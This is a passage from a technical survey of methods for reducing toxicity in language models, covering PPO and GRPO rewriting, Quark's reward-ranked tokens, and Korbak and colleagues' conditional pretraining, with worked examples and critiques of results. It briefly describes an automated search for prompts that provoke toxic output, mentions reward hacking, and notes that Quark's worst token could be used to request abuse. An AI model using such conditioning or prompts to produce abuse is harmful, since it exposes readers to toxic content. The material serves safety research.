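Researchers have since used the same kind of training to make models rewrite toxic messages politely without changing their meaning. *Marsan at PAN 2024 TextDetox* (Najafi, Tavan and Colreavy, 2024), an entry in a public competition, first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on pairs of toxic and polite sentences. It then used PPO to train the model on a toxicity classifier's score, with a KL penalty for departing from the version trained on the pairs.

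PPO improved the English results modestly. The competition's joint score, which combines non-toxicity, similarity to the original and closeness to human rewrites, rose from 0.518 to 0.541 on the development data. The system came second when people judged 100 of its English rewrites. Its reward did not measure whether a rewrite kept the original's meaning, and Najafi and colleagues left such a term for future work. Similarity to the original still rose slightly, from 0.875 to 0.89, perhaps because the KL penalty kept the policy near a model that already rewrote faithfully.

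Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, added the missing term. Their reward for rewriting a message $s$ as $o$ is

$$R(s,o) = \lambda\,\mathrm{NonToxic}(o) + \mathrm{Sim}(s,o),$$

where one classifier estimates the probability that the rewrite is non-toxic and another network measures how close the two sentences are in meaning. With $\lambda$ at 1, "Have a nice day" might earn 1.0 + 0.1 as a rewrite of an angry complaint about taxes. A polite version of the complaint might earn 0.95 + 0.85.

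Models of 7 and 8 billion parameters were trained with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a relative of PPO. The policy generates four rewrites of each message. GRPO computes each rewrite's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. For example, rewards of 1.9, 1.5, 1.1 and 0.7 become advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The group average serves as the baseline, as the greedy continuation does in Reinforce-Detoxify.

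Yu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a filtered fifth of the available sentence pairs, then with GRPO. An automatic classifier accepted 96.0% of its rewrites as non-toxic, compared with 86.1% for the same model trained on all the pairs without reinforcement learning. Similarity hardly changed, at 82.4 and 83.1. But the share of grammatically acceptable rewrites fell from 93.1% to 88.4%, and fluency was the only tested quality not included in the reward. The method also handled implicit toxicity poorly, which they attribute to a lack of such examples in the training data. Najafi and colleagues had used reinforcement learning for this task a year earlier, though Yu and colleagues describe their own work as the first to do so.

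Adding similarity to the reward doesn't guarantee that a faithful rewrite wins. *AMEND* (2026), which chooses among finished rewrites without reinforcement learning, includes a warning about weighted sums. It weights non-toxicity at 0.55, similarity at 0.30 and fluency at 0.15. A fluent, harmless sentence on another subject, with a similarity of 0.2, would score 0.76. A faithful rewrite with a toxicity of 0.4 and a similarity and fluency of 0.9 would score 0.735. *AMEND* therefore rejects any rewrite with a similarity below 0.72 or a fluency below 0.70 before it compares the sums.

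The original task of continuing a prompt is still used to test new training methods. Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, a worked example for its TRL software library, covers models from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo to test a way of finding harmful training samples. Their program runs PPO for a few rounds, estimates how leaving out each sample would have changed the final policy, drops the worst samples and repeats the rounds without them. On average, this reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as ordinary PPO.

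*Dr. Post-Training* (2026) follows Hugging Face's example and uses different classifiers for the reward and the test, which avoids the overlap in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Judging by its name, the test classifier, da-electra-hatespeech-detection, was built for Danish, but the prompts are in English.

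## The Quark algorithm for training on samples ranked by toxicity

PPO needs an extra network to estimate future reward, a limit on the size of each update, and several settings that are easy to get wrong. In 2022 Lu and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, tried to replace it with ordinary next-token prediction. Their method, Quark (short for Quantized Reward Konditioning), ranks a model's own continuations by toxicity, marks each one with a token for its rank, and trains the model to write each continuation after its token. When people use the model, a program always supplies the token for the least toxic rank. Facebook's "safe" and "unsafe" tokens had worked in much the same way, but they marked replies written by people. Quark has the model keep generating new text to rank, so the model also learns from its own toxic output, as it would with a policy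 gradient.

### Asking a model for a high score

Conditioning on reward came from game playing and robot control. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) represented each recorded attempt at a task as a sequence of three repeating items: the total reward still to come, the current state, and the action taken. A GPT-style model learned to predict each action from the items before it. To use the model, a program supplies a target total reward and, after each action, subtracts the reward just received from that target.

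Chen and colleagues' simplest example is finding the shortest path through a network of points, where each step earns −1 until the goal is reached. The training data are random walks. From a given point, three walks might go on to collect −2, −5 and −9. Given a target of −2, the model picks the step that the quickest walk took. This method produced optimal paths without any expert examples. On nine datasets of simulated robot movement, the model averaged 74.7 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, compared with 63.9 for a strong version of Q-learning and 46.4 for plain imitation of all the data.

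The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the central limitation of this approach as difficulty with trajectory stitching, or joining the good start of one recorded attempt to the good end of another. Unlike the Decision Transformer, Quark treats a whole continuation as a single action with a single score, so it has no running total to update. It also adds fresh samples throughout training instead of learning from a fixed dataset. These samples may help with stitching, since the model can write a combination that no earlier sample contained and then learn from its score.

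### The steps of one round

Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Training goes as follows:

1. The model writes a continuation for each prompt.
2. Perspective scores the continuations. The reward runs from 0 for toxic text to 1 for harmless text.
3. A program sorts the whole pool of continuations by reward and cuts it into five groups of equal size.
4. The program puts a token for the group in front of each prompt. These five tokens are new to GPT-2's vocabulary, and the model learns what they mean during training.
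5. The model trains on the pool by next-token prediction, with a KL term that keeps it close to the original GPT-2.
6. The model writes a new continuation for each prompt, this time after the best group's token. The new continuations join the old ones in the pool, and the process returns to step 2.

The toxicity run lasted 8,000 updates of 128 continuations each, with a round of sampling every 500 updates. At one continuation per prompt per round, the 16 rounds produced 1.36 million continuations to score. At Perspective's free rate of one query per second, scoring them would have taken 16 days, and Lu and colleagues thank the Perspective team for a larger quota. The training took about 100 GPU hours.

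### The objective

At step 5, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{k}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}^k}\Big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x,r_k)\;-\;\beta\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t},r_k)\big)\Big].$$

Here $k$ is a group drawn at random from 1 to 5, $\mathcal{D}^k$ is the set of continuations in that group, $r_k$ is the group's token, $p_0$ is the original GPT-2, and the coefficient $\beta$ is 0.05.

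The first term is ordinary language modelling with one extra token in the input, so training on an abusive continuation makes it more likely, but only after the token for the most toxic group. A policy gradient would make the same continuation less likely, with no group token involved.

Quark uses Perspective's score only to assign each continuation to a group, and the score doesn't appear in the objective. This makes Quark insensitive to how Jigsaw calibrates the scores and prevents one extreme score from dominating an update. However, ranking discards the distances between scores, so two neighbouring groups get different tokens even if their scores differ by only 0.02.

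The KL term compares the two models' whole distributions at every token, with GPT-2's distribution first (the opposite order from PPO's penalty). Suppose the next word can only be "fool" or "friend". GPT-2 gives them 40% and 60%, and the trained model, after the best token, gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence is

$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1}+0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9}\approx 0.31 \text{ nats},$$

which costs 0.016 at a $\beta$ of 0.05. A cheaper method looks only at the word in the sample and takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for it. That gives 1.39 if the word is "fool" and −0.41 if it is "friend". Averaged over many samples from GPT-2, the result is the same 0.31, but each single estimate is noisy.

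### Ten continuations in one round

In this invented example, the pool holds one continuation for each of ten prompts, so each of the five groups has two members. Group 5 is the best.

| Prompt | Continuation | Reward | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was | warm and tasted of leeks. | 0.97 | 5 |
| Our teacher said | the test would be on Friday. | 0.96 | 5 |
| The bus driver | waited for the last passenger. | 0.93 | 4 |
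| My brother thinks | the film was too long. | 0.91 | 4 |
| The mayor's speech | was dull from start to finish. | 0.84 | 3 |
| Fans of that team | never stop complaining. | 0.74 | 3 |
| The referee was | blind or just lazy. | 0.55 | 2 |
| Anyone who votes for him | has no sense. | 0.45 | 2 |
| That cook is | a useless clown. | 0.21 | 1 |
| People like her | are stupid and disgusting. | 0.08 | 1 |

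The model now trains on all ten samples. It learns to write "warm and tasted of leeks" after the group 5 token followed by "The soup was", and "a useless clown" after the group 1 token followed by "That cook is". It then continues all ten prompts again, with the group 5 token before each one.

Suppose the new continuations receive rewards of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.70 and 0.50. The pool now has twenty continuations, four in each group. The best group contains the rewards 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. The remark about the long film drops from group 4 to group 3, and "has no sense" drops from group 2 to group 1. Their scores haven't changed, but the standard for every token rises as the pool improves.

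A single round works like a filter that keeps the best fifth of the pool. If the model learned the best group perfectly, the texts in it would become five times as likely as they were in the pool. That is a mild change compared with a policy gradient, but it compounds over rounds, and after 16 of them the upper limit on the increase is a factor of $5^{16}$, or about 150 billion.

The example also shows a weakness, which is that the token reflects the prompt as well as the continuation. "Anyone who votes for him" makes an insult likely, so "has no sense" may be about as mild as GPT-2 gets after that prompt, yet it lands in group 2. "The soup was" easily leads to a continuation in group 5. This evidently didn't prevent Quark from reducing toxicity. But when Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) used Quark to summarise Reddit posts in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual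 Feedback*, they found they had to sample many summaries of each post and rank each post's summaries separately, a change they call crucial.

### Steering away without erasing

A model trained with Quark can still write abuse, although Lu and colleagues describe the method as "unlearning". The model learns to restrict abuse to particular tokens, and it continues to train on abuse because the most toxic group of samples stays in the data until the end. In their measurements, the toxicity of the output fell at every step from the worst token to the best. Anyone who can choose the token can therefore request the most toxic output available, as with Facebook's "unsafe" token.

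Output also became less toxic during training for all five tokens, including the worst. The re-sorting probably explains this. Each round adds mostly harmless text to the pool, so the worst fifth comes to include milder continuations.

For a public release, Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the learned numbers that represent the low-reward tokens, so that nobody can condition on them. They expect this to reduce unwanted output but not to rule it out. Because the rest of the network would be unchanged, someone with the weights could probably train a replacement token. Someone could also reverse the ranking and use the same procedure to produce a deliberately toxic model. Lu and colleagues mention malicious use but consider the added risk minimal, since people can already fine-tune models for such purposes.

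### Toxicity and fluency of GPT-2 Large

Lu and colleagues used the test set-up from *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021). Each model generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts (only 1,000 for PPLM, which is slow), sampling only from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. A second test used WritingPrompts, a collection of story prompts not used in training.

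| Model | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs | Toxicity probability, story prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.85 | 0.610 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.86 | 0.590 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 | 0.363 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.84 | 0.050 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 | 0.156 |
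| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.80 | 0.048 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.80 | 0.018 |

GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 5,200 of the 10,000 prompts, compared with 440 for the model trained with PPO and 350 for the one trained with Quark. If every continuation were equally likely to be toxic, Quark would have reduced the probability for each one from about 2.9% to 0.14%.

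The gap of 90 prompts between PPO and Quark is probably too large to result from the choice of prompts. It could still reflect a lucky training run, since Lu and colleagues lacked the computing power to repeat their experiments often enough for error bars. They also describe a search over Quark's settings (the number of groups, $\beta$, and how often to sample) but none over the settings of PPO, which they implemented themselves, so a better-tuned PPO might have come closer.

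Perspective supplied both the reward and the test scores, so its errors could make both trained models, Quark and PPO, appear less toxic than they were. Because both had this advantage, comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing them with the older methods. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) judges detoxification methods by whether they reach lower toxicity at similar perplexity, because the two measures have different scales. Quark had both lower toxicity and lower perplexity than PPO, so their ranking doesn't depend on how toxicity is weighed against fluency.

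The perplexities of the four older methods are misleading. Lu and colleagues took them from Liu and colleagues, whose own figure for the untreated GPT-2 was 25.45, not 11.31. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the two sets of numbers evidently come from different measurements. It is safer to compare each method with the GPT-2 figure from the same paper:

| Method | Perplexity of GPT-2 in the same paper | Perplexity of the method | Rise |
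|---|---|---|---|
| Quark | 11.31 | 12.47 | 10% |
| PPO | 11.31 | 14.27 | 26% |
| DAPT | 25.45 | 31.21 | 23% |
| DExperts | 25.45 | 32.41 | 27% |
| PPLM | 25.45 | 32.58 | 28% |
| GeDi | 25.45 | 60.03 | 136% |

Quark still performs best, but DAPT and DExperts no longer appear to have almost tripled GPT-2's perplexity. Wu and colleagues later measured DExperts' perplexity at more than twice GPT-2's, so the true gap remains uncertain.

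The toxicity figures for GPT-2 and the older methods also match those of Liu and colleagues exactly, so they come from an older version of Perspective than the one Lu and colleagues queried in 2022. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues rescored the same Quark model in late 2023, its toxicity probability fell from 0.035 to 0.018. A shift of that size could affect the gap between Quark and PPO if the two were scored with different versions, but it is too small to explain the drop from 0.520 to 0.035.

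With a sentiment classifier as the reward, Quark again had a small lead over PPO. After prompts that GPT-2 had always continued negatively, 46.6% of Quark's continuations were positive, compared with 43.1% of PPO's and 36.4% of DExperts'. Quark did less well at reducing repetition, which a program can count. People rated its text 2.77 out of 5 overall, compared with 1.96 for a normally trained model and 3.00 for unlikelihood training alone. Combining Quark with unlikelihood training raised the rating to 3.87.

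### Human ratings of Quark's text

Lu and colleagues' table doesn't fully support their claim that people rated Quark's text as less toxic, more topical and more fluent than every other method's, on both sets of prompts. In each pair of figures below, the first is the share of comparisons that Quark won on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and the second is the share it lost.

| Quark against | Less toxic | More topical | More fluent |
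|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 21% – 7% | 22% – 14% | 26% – 19% |
| PPLM | 20% – 8% | 23% – 14% | 27% – 17% |
| GeDi | 15% – 6% | 21% – 13% | 29% – 15% |
| DExperts | 14% – 10% | 18% – 18% | 26% – 21% |
| DAPT | 12% – 12% | 20% – 16% | 23% – 18% |
| PPO | 12% – 12% | 22% – 14% | 28% – 18% |

Quark tied with PPO and DAPT on toxicity and with DExperts on topicality. On the story prompts, it won every toxicity comparison (15% to 8% against PPO) but tied with the untreated GPT-2 on topicality.

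Each pairing covers 100 prompts, with two comparisons per prompt and three judges per comparison. If the percentages refer to 200 comparisons, Quark's lead over DExperts is 28 wins to 20, which could easily be chance, while its lead over GPT-2 is 42 to 14, which is unlikely to be.

The ties with PPO and DAPT don't mean that the three models are equally safe. Perspective's test counts the worst of 25 continuations, while the raters saw continuations picked at random. Even the untreated GPT-2 rarely writes something toxic in a single attempt, and the raters saw no difference in about three quarters of the comparisons with PPO and DAPT. Human ratings like these can detect a general change in tone, but comparing rare failures would take far more comparisons or prompts chosen to provoke abuse. The tie with DAPT is still striking, because DAPT's toxicity probability, as measured by Perspective,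 was ten times as high as Quark's.

Raters found Quark's text slightly more fluent than GPT-2's, although its perplexity was higher, and their topicality ratings give no sign that it avoided toxicity by changing the subject. In one sample, the prompt says that President Obama supports hate crimes legislation, and Quark's model adds a bland but on-topic continuation, that he "would work to ensure that the law is applied fairly."

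### Tokens, groups and fresh samples

Lu and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by changing one or two at a time and evaluating the results on validation prompts.

| Token used for new samples | Groups used in training | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | All | 0.035 | 12.72 | 0.79 |
| Random | All | 0.109 | 12.40 | 0.80 |
| None, original GPT-2 writes them | All | 0.183 | 12.53 | 0.78 |
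| Best | Best only | 0.014 | 21.92 | 0.43 |
| No tokens anywhere | Best only | 0.146 | 14.19 | 0.73 |

When the original GPT-2 wrote all the samples, so that the trained model never learned from its own text, the toxicity probability on the test prompts was 0.183, down from 0.520 before training. Labelling GPT-2's own output by rank therefore accounts for most of the improvement. Exploration, in which the trained model generated new samples after the best token, cut the remaining toxicity by four fifths. Sampling more often, with the number of updates held constant, also lowered toxicity and made the text more varied.

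Training only on the best group reduced toxicity further, to 0.014, but nearly halved the number of distinct word pairs. Liu and colleagues counted these pairs across all 25 continuations of a prompt, so the model may have repeated itself between continuations as well as within them. Perplexity rose to 21.92. Because repetitive text usually has low perplexity, the text must also have become strange.

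Lu and colleagues suspect that training on the best group alone causes overfitting, and the arithmetic supports this. The model trains on 64,000 continuations between rounds of sampling, while the best group initially holds 17,000. Training on all five groups takes only about 12,800 of these from the best group, less than one pass through it, whereas training on the best group alone makes nearly four passes. The other groups also give the model a wide range of ordinary text to imitate.

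Chen and colleagues had run a similar test with their robots, imitating only the best-scoring part of the data. On one walking task, imitating the top 10% scored 78.8, compared with 74.0 for the Decision Transformer. A robot can walk the same way every time without performing worse, but a language model is useless if it always writes the same sentence, even a harmless one.

When training used only the best group, toxicity probability was 0.014 with the token and 0.146 without it. This gap is hard to explain because every text in that group has the same token, so the token carries no information and removing it should make little difference. Lu and colleagues present the second figure as evidence that the tokens help, but don't discuss why a constant token would. The two runs may have differed in some other way.

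Lu and colleagues found that using more groups lowered toxicity but made the language slightly worse. With ten groups instead of five, the best token stands for the top tenth of the pool, which sets a higher target for the model.

### Removing the KL term

Without a KL penalty, the PPO policies of Ziegler and colleagues and Faal and colleagues had collapsed into repeated words. Quark's model hardly changed.

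| KL term | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, over the whole vocabulary | 0.035 | 12.72 | 0.79 |
| Estimated from the sampled token | 0.038 | 13.86 | 0.80 |
| None | 0.031 | 13.29 | 0.79 |

Perplexity rose by less than 5%. The noisy estimate did slightly worse than no term on both toxicity and perplexity. Increasing $\beta$ improved fluency but raised toxicity a little, so the exact term gives a developer some control over the balance between fluency and toxicity.

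A likely reason for this stability is that the training data already keep the model close to GPT-2. The pool starts with GPT-2's own writing, nothing is removed from it, and the model has to imitate all of it. The experiment with the best group fits this explanation. When the model stopped training on the other four groups, its text deteriorated badly, even though the KL term was apparently still in place.

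However, a very similar method did need the KL term. ALT (alignment with textual feedback), by Abadal Lloret and colleagues at ETH Zürich and IBM, replaces Quark's learned tokens with words that GPT-2 already knows: "very toxic", "toxic", "medium toxic", "slightly toxic" and "nontoxic". It keeps Quark's ranking by Perspective, five groups, value of $\beta$ and 16 rounds. Abadal Lloret and colleagues report that, on the toxicity task, the KL term was important for avoiding a model that scored low on toxicity but wrote gibberish. They give no figures or samples for the run without it.

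With the term, ALT reached a toxicity probability of 0.004 and a perplexity of 12.31. Abadal Lloret and colleagues say it reduced toxicity by 62% compared with PPO, which matches a fall in expected maximum toxicity from 0.218 to 0.082. But PPO's score dates from 2022, while ALT's comes from a newer version of Perspective, and the change of version alone had lowered Quark's score from 0.196 to 0.148. If PPO's score would have fallen by the same proportion, the reduction is closer to 50%.

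The comparison with Quark's 0.148 uses the same version for both, but only ALT had trained on scores from the newer version. ALT's loss also includes an entropy bonus. These differences may explain part of ALT's lead over Quark, which Abadal Lloret and colleagues suggest is due to the words.

ALT's summarisation and dialogue experiments worked without the KL term. The paper hypothesises that this was because they began with a model already fine-tuned for a well-defined task, while the toxicity experiment used a plain pretrained model to continue a few words in any direction. This could explain the difference between ALT's own tasks, but not the difference from Quark, which used the same pretrained model for the same toxicity task.

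Neither group tested other explanations, but three differences between the experiments seem relevant:

- **The entropy bonus.** Without a KL term, little except next-token prediction stops the bonus from moving probability to tokens that make no sense. OpenAI's sentiment policy also wrote gibberish when it had an entropy bonus in place of a KL penalty. The bonus can't be the whole cause, because ALT kept it for summarisation, where the text stayed fluent without the KL term. For that task, though, the model sampled only from its more likely tokens during training, while for toxicity it sampled from the whole vocabulary.
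- **The number of updates.** ALT made 32,000 updates on batches of 32 continuations, and Quark 8,000 on batches of 128. Both saw about a million continuations at the same initial learning rate, but four times as many steps could have taken ALT's model further from GPT-2.
- **The classifier.** The newer version of Perspective may have given nonsense better scores than the older one did. Nonsense would then have reached the best group more often, and each round of sampling would have produced more of it.

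Training Quark with ALT's entropy bonus and no KL term would test the first of these directly.

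## Pretraining on text labelled by a toxicity classifier

Quark and the policy-gradient methods start from a language model that has already learned to write toxic text. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues instead used the classifier during pretraining on web text. Most of their methods kept the toxic text in the training data and used the classifier's scores to change how the model learned from it.

The toxicity scores came from the Detoxify classifier. Nobody compared or rated any text for the experiment, although the paper's title refers to human preferences. The reward for a sentence was the negative of Detoxify's estimated probability that the sentence was toxic, so it ranged from −1 to 0.

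### Five ways to use the scores

Korbak and colleagues trained a model from random weights, using the 124-million-parameter architecture of the smallest GPT-2. Their training set held 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books and other text. This came to 3.32 billion tokens, about the right number for a model of this size according to published scaling laws. Detoxify had been trained on short comments, so they split each document into sentences and scored each sentence separately. They also ran the whole comparison with two other automatic rewards, one that penalized personal information such as phone numbers and one that penalized untidy Python code.

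Ordinary pretraining maximises $\log \pi_\theta(x)$, the log-probability of each document $x$ under the model. In the formulas below, $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ are the document's sentences, $x_{i,j}$ is token $j$ of sentence $i$, and $R(x_i)$ is the reward for sentence $i$. Every probability is conditional on all preceding text.

Filtering trains only on documents whose average reward is above a threshold $t$:

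$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{filter}} = \begin{cases}\log \pi_\theta(x) & \text{if } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R(x_i) > t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The model repeats the remaining documents until it has seen as many tokens as the others.

Conditional training keeps every document and puts a token $c_i$ in front of each sentence, "good" if its reward reaches the threshold and "bad" if not:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}} = \log \pi_\theta(c_1, x_1, c_2, x_2, \ldots, c_n, x_n).$$

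To generate text, a program supplies the "good" token and then sets the probability of both tokens to zero, so that the model cannot switch to "bad" halfway through. CTRL, a language model that Keskar and colleagues published in 2019, had earlier learned from documents that began with a control code describing the text. Gehman and colleagues applied the same idea to toxicity in 2020 and called it attribute conditioning. Korbak and colleagues found that a token before every sentence worked substantially better than one at the start of a document.

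Unlikelihood training treats good sentences normally and pushes down the probability of every token in a bad one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = \sum_{R(x_i)>t}\log \pi_\theta(x_i) + \alpha \sum_{R(x_i)\le t}\ \sum_j \log\big(1-\pi_\theta(x_{i,j})\big).$$

Reward-weighted regression has no threshold. The model imitates every sentence, but a low reward makes the sentence count for less:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}} = \sum_i e^{R(x_i)/\beta}\,\log \pi_\theta(x_i).$$

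Advantage-weighted regression adds an output layer that estimates, at each token, what reward the sentence will get. The weight then depends on whether the sentence turns out better or worse than this estimate $V_{i,j}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AWR}} = \sum_{i,j}\Big[\alpha\, e^{(R(x_i)-V_{i,j})/\beta}\,\log \pi_\theta(x_{i,j}) - (1-\alpha)\big(V_{i,j}-R(x_i)\big)^2\Big].$$

An invented document shows how the methods differ. The example uses the settings from the toxicity runs: a toxicity threshold of 0.00056 for the "good" token, a threshold of 0.00078 for filtering and unlikelihood, and a $\beta$ of 1. The last column assumes that the model predicts a reward of −0.05 at every token.

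| Sentence | Toxicity | Conditional training | Unlikelihood | Reward weight | Advantage weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council met on Monday. | 0.0004 | "good" | imitate | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| It voted to close the library. | 0.0005 | "good" | imitate | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Nobody trusts the mayor any more. | 0.003 | "bad" | push down | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Only a moron would vote for him. | 0.92 | "bad" | push down | 0.40 | 0.42 |

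The document's average toxicity is 0.23, so filtering drops all of it, including three sentences that contain no abuse. Filtering can also remove harmless writing by and about minorities. The thresholds are so low that "bad" covers far more than insults, including the remark about the mayor. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of harmless words such as "a" and "for" along with "moron". Under the two regression methods, the insult has about 40% of the weight of an ordinary sentence, so the model still learns to write it.

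### Lower toxicity with little loss of ability

In the main test, each model generated 4,096 samples of 10 to 128 tokens without a prompt, and Detoxify scored them. Mean toxicity was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training, about thirteen times lower. These are plain averages, so they are much smaller than the figures from RealToxicityPrompts. They imply that at most 2.8% of the samples scored 0.5 or more after ordinary training, and at most 0.22%, or nine samples, after conditional training.

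Filtering gave the second-lowest toxicity. Unlikelihood also reduced toxicity substantially, but the two regression methods barely improved on ordinary training, as expected from their mild weights. With conditional training and filtering, toxicity was still falling when the training data ran out.

As a rough test of general ability, Korbak and colleagues estimated each model's KL divergence from GPT-3 (lower is better), using 4,096 of GPT-3's texts. Among the five alternatives, conditional training had both the lowest divergence and the lowest toxicity. They acknowledge that the measure is biased towards models trained, like GPT-3, without any constraint on toxicity.

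Two benchmarks, LAMBADA and GLUE, gave similar results. On LAMBADA, which requires a model to predict the last word of a passage, the conditional model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one. The other methods lost accuracy, and unlikelihood scored very low. For GLUE, the team fine-tuned each model on eight language-understanding tasks to test what it had learned about language, regardless of what it writes. The table gives average GLUE scores for the toxicity models and for the models trained to avoid personal information.

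| Objective | GLUE, toxicity models | Batch size in pretraining | GLUE, personal-information models (batch size 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.1 | 64 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 64 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 64 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 64 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 1,024 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 1,024 | 70.1 |

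Conditional training's drop of 0.7 points is about the size of the variation between repeated runs. A network with random weights, fine-tuned in the same way, scored 53.4, so reward-weighted regression seems to have learned very little from 3.32 billion tokens. The reward is unlikely to be the cause, since weights between 0.37 and 1 make this objective almost the same as ordinary training. Batch size is a more likely cause, because a batch of 1,024 gives one sixteenth as many updates as a batch of 64 on the same text, and both regression methods did well on the other task with the smaller batch. Korbak and colleagues chose batch sizes by training loss, which may have been a poor criterion for these two methods. Their poor results on toxicity are therefore weak evidence against weighting by reward in general.

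None of the methods led to the collapse that OpenAI had seen without a KL penalty. Conditional training somewhat reduced the variety of vocabulary across samples but hardly increased repetition within a sample. Reward hacking is harder here than with a policy gradient, because the model learns only from text in the Pile and not from its own samples.

As with Quark, however, the same classifier guided the training and scored the results, so the test could not reveal abuse that Detoxify misses. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues guarded against this by filtering a model's outputs with a BERT classifier and scoring the results with a separate one, Perspective. Korbak and colleagues also report no human ratings of the samples.

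### Ten rounds of adversarial prompts

Samples written without a prompt say little about how a model responds to provocation. Korbak and colleagues therefore had InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, search for prompts that would draw out toxic text. The search began with difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and repeated three steps:

1. The model under test writes 512 continuations of each new prompt, and Detoxify scores them.
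2. A program picks four prompts from the pool, strongly favouring those with toxic continuations. A prompt with an average of 0.5 is about 55 times as likely to be picked as one with an average of 0.1.
3. InstructGPT reads the four as examples and writes 20 new prompts for the pool.

After ten rounds, the conditional model's continuations were still up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary model's. But the search kept finding worse prompts, and toxicity had not levelled off for any method, so all of the models would probably have looked worse with more rounds.

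The prompts that led to the most toxic continuations from the ordinary model were strings of obscene insults, and those continuations had an average toxicity score of 0.96. The worst prompts for the conditional model were also insults, but their continuations averaged 0.16.

Unlikelihood was the most robust method against toxic prompts by a wide margin. One of the most effective prompts against it was the single letter "B", which had an average score of only 0.008. The same model had done very badly on LAMBADA, so it may be robust partly because it processes prompts less well. On personal information, unlikelihood was the least robust method.

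### Feedback only after pretraining

Developers usually pretrain a model on raw text and correct its behaviour afterwards. To compare this with using the five objectives from the start, Korbak and colleagues took the ordinary model at 50% and 90% of its training. They then trained it with each objective on the remaining tokens, 1.66 billion in the first case and roughly 300 million in the second. Both are large amounts of fine-tuning, since other projects they cite used between 0.1% and 1.6% of their training budget for it.

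Conditional training from the start still gave the lowest toxicity, by a clear margin. The paper shows the toxicity results only as curves, but it gives figures for personal information, where the penalty was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels only for the second half, and 0.0023 with labels only for the last tenth.

The comparison changes both the timing and the amount of feedback, because a model that gets labels earlier also sees more labelled text. Korbak and colleagues attribute the improvement to the amount. Late conditional training was also at a disadvantage because its two control tokens were new to the model. Adding them made the model worse for about the first 100 million tokens, which is a third of the shorter run.

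The result is also limited because the comparison leaves out fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty, the usual method in RLHF. Korbak and colleagues say in a footnote that they tried it but left it out because its results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. They give no figures or settings, so readers cannot tell whether the method was unsuited to the task or needed better tuning. Other researchers had made it work, as Lu and colleagues' PPO baseline shows.

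The published evidence therefore supports the claim that classifier labels throughout pretraining work better than the same kind of labels in supervised fine-tuning at the end, which is narrower than the paper's challenge to "standard practice". It is still an open question whether they would beat a well-tuned PPO run, in which the model learns from its own samples. The abstract of Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), more carefully compares early feedback with "using it only during supervised finetuning".

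### Instructions in NVIDIA's models and control tokens in PaLM 2

In the same month as Korbak and colleagues, a team at NVIDIA published a similar method for models up to ten times as large. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023) split a corpus of 339 billion tokens into 2,000-token samples, scored each with Perspective, and trained on a subset. Only 4.14% of the samples scored 0.5 or more, but the share was 18% in one collection of books.

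They labelled samples with either a rounded score, such as "toxicity: 0.1", or a sentence in plain English, such as "This is a non-toxic post." In the plain-English version, about 35% of the samples got a label. They left samples with middling scores unlabelled, along with a random tenth of the clearly toxic and clearly harmless ones, the latter so that the model would learn to work without instructions.

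The test put the harmless label before each of the roughly 100,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. Averaged over four models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the plain-English labels cut the toxicity probability by 61%, while replacing the toxic samples with harmless ones cut it by 17%. Accuracy on five standard benchmarks stayed about the same. Most of the reduction depended on adding the label at the time of use, so the models had mainly learned to produce less toxic text when given the label, as with Facebook's "safe" token. Here too, the same classifier (Perspective) labelled the data and scored the output. Prabhumoye and colleagues also found that labelling shorter samples worked better than labelling whole documents, and Korbak and colleagues likewise preferred single sentences.

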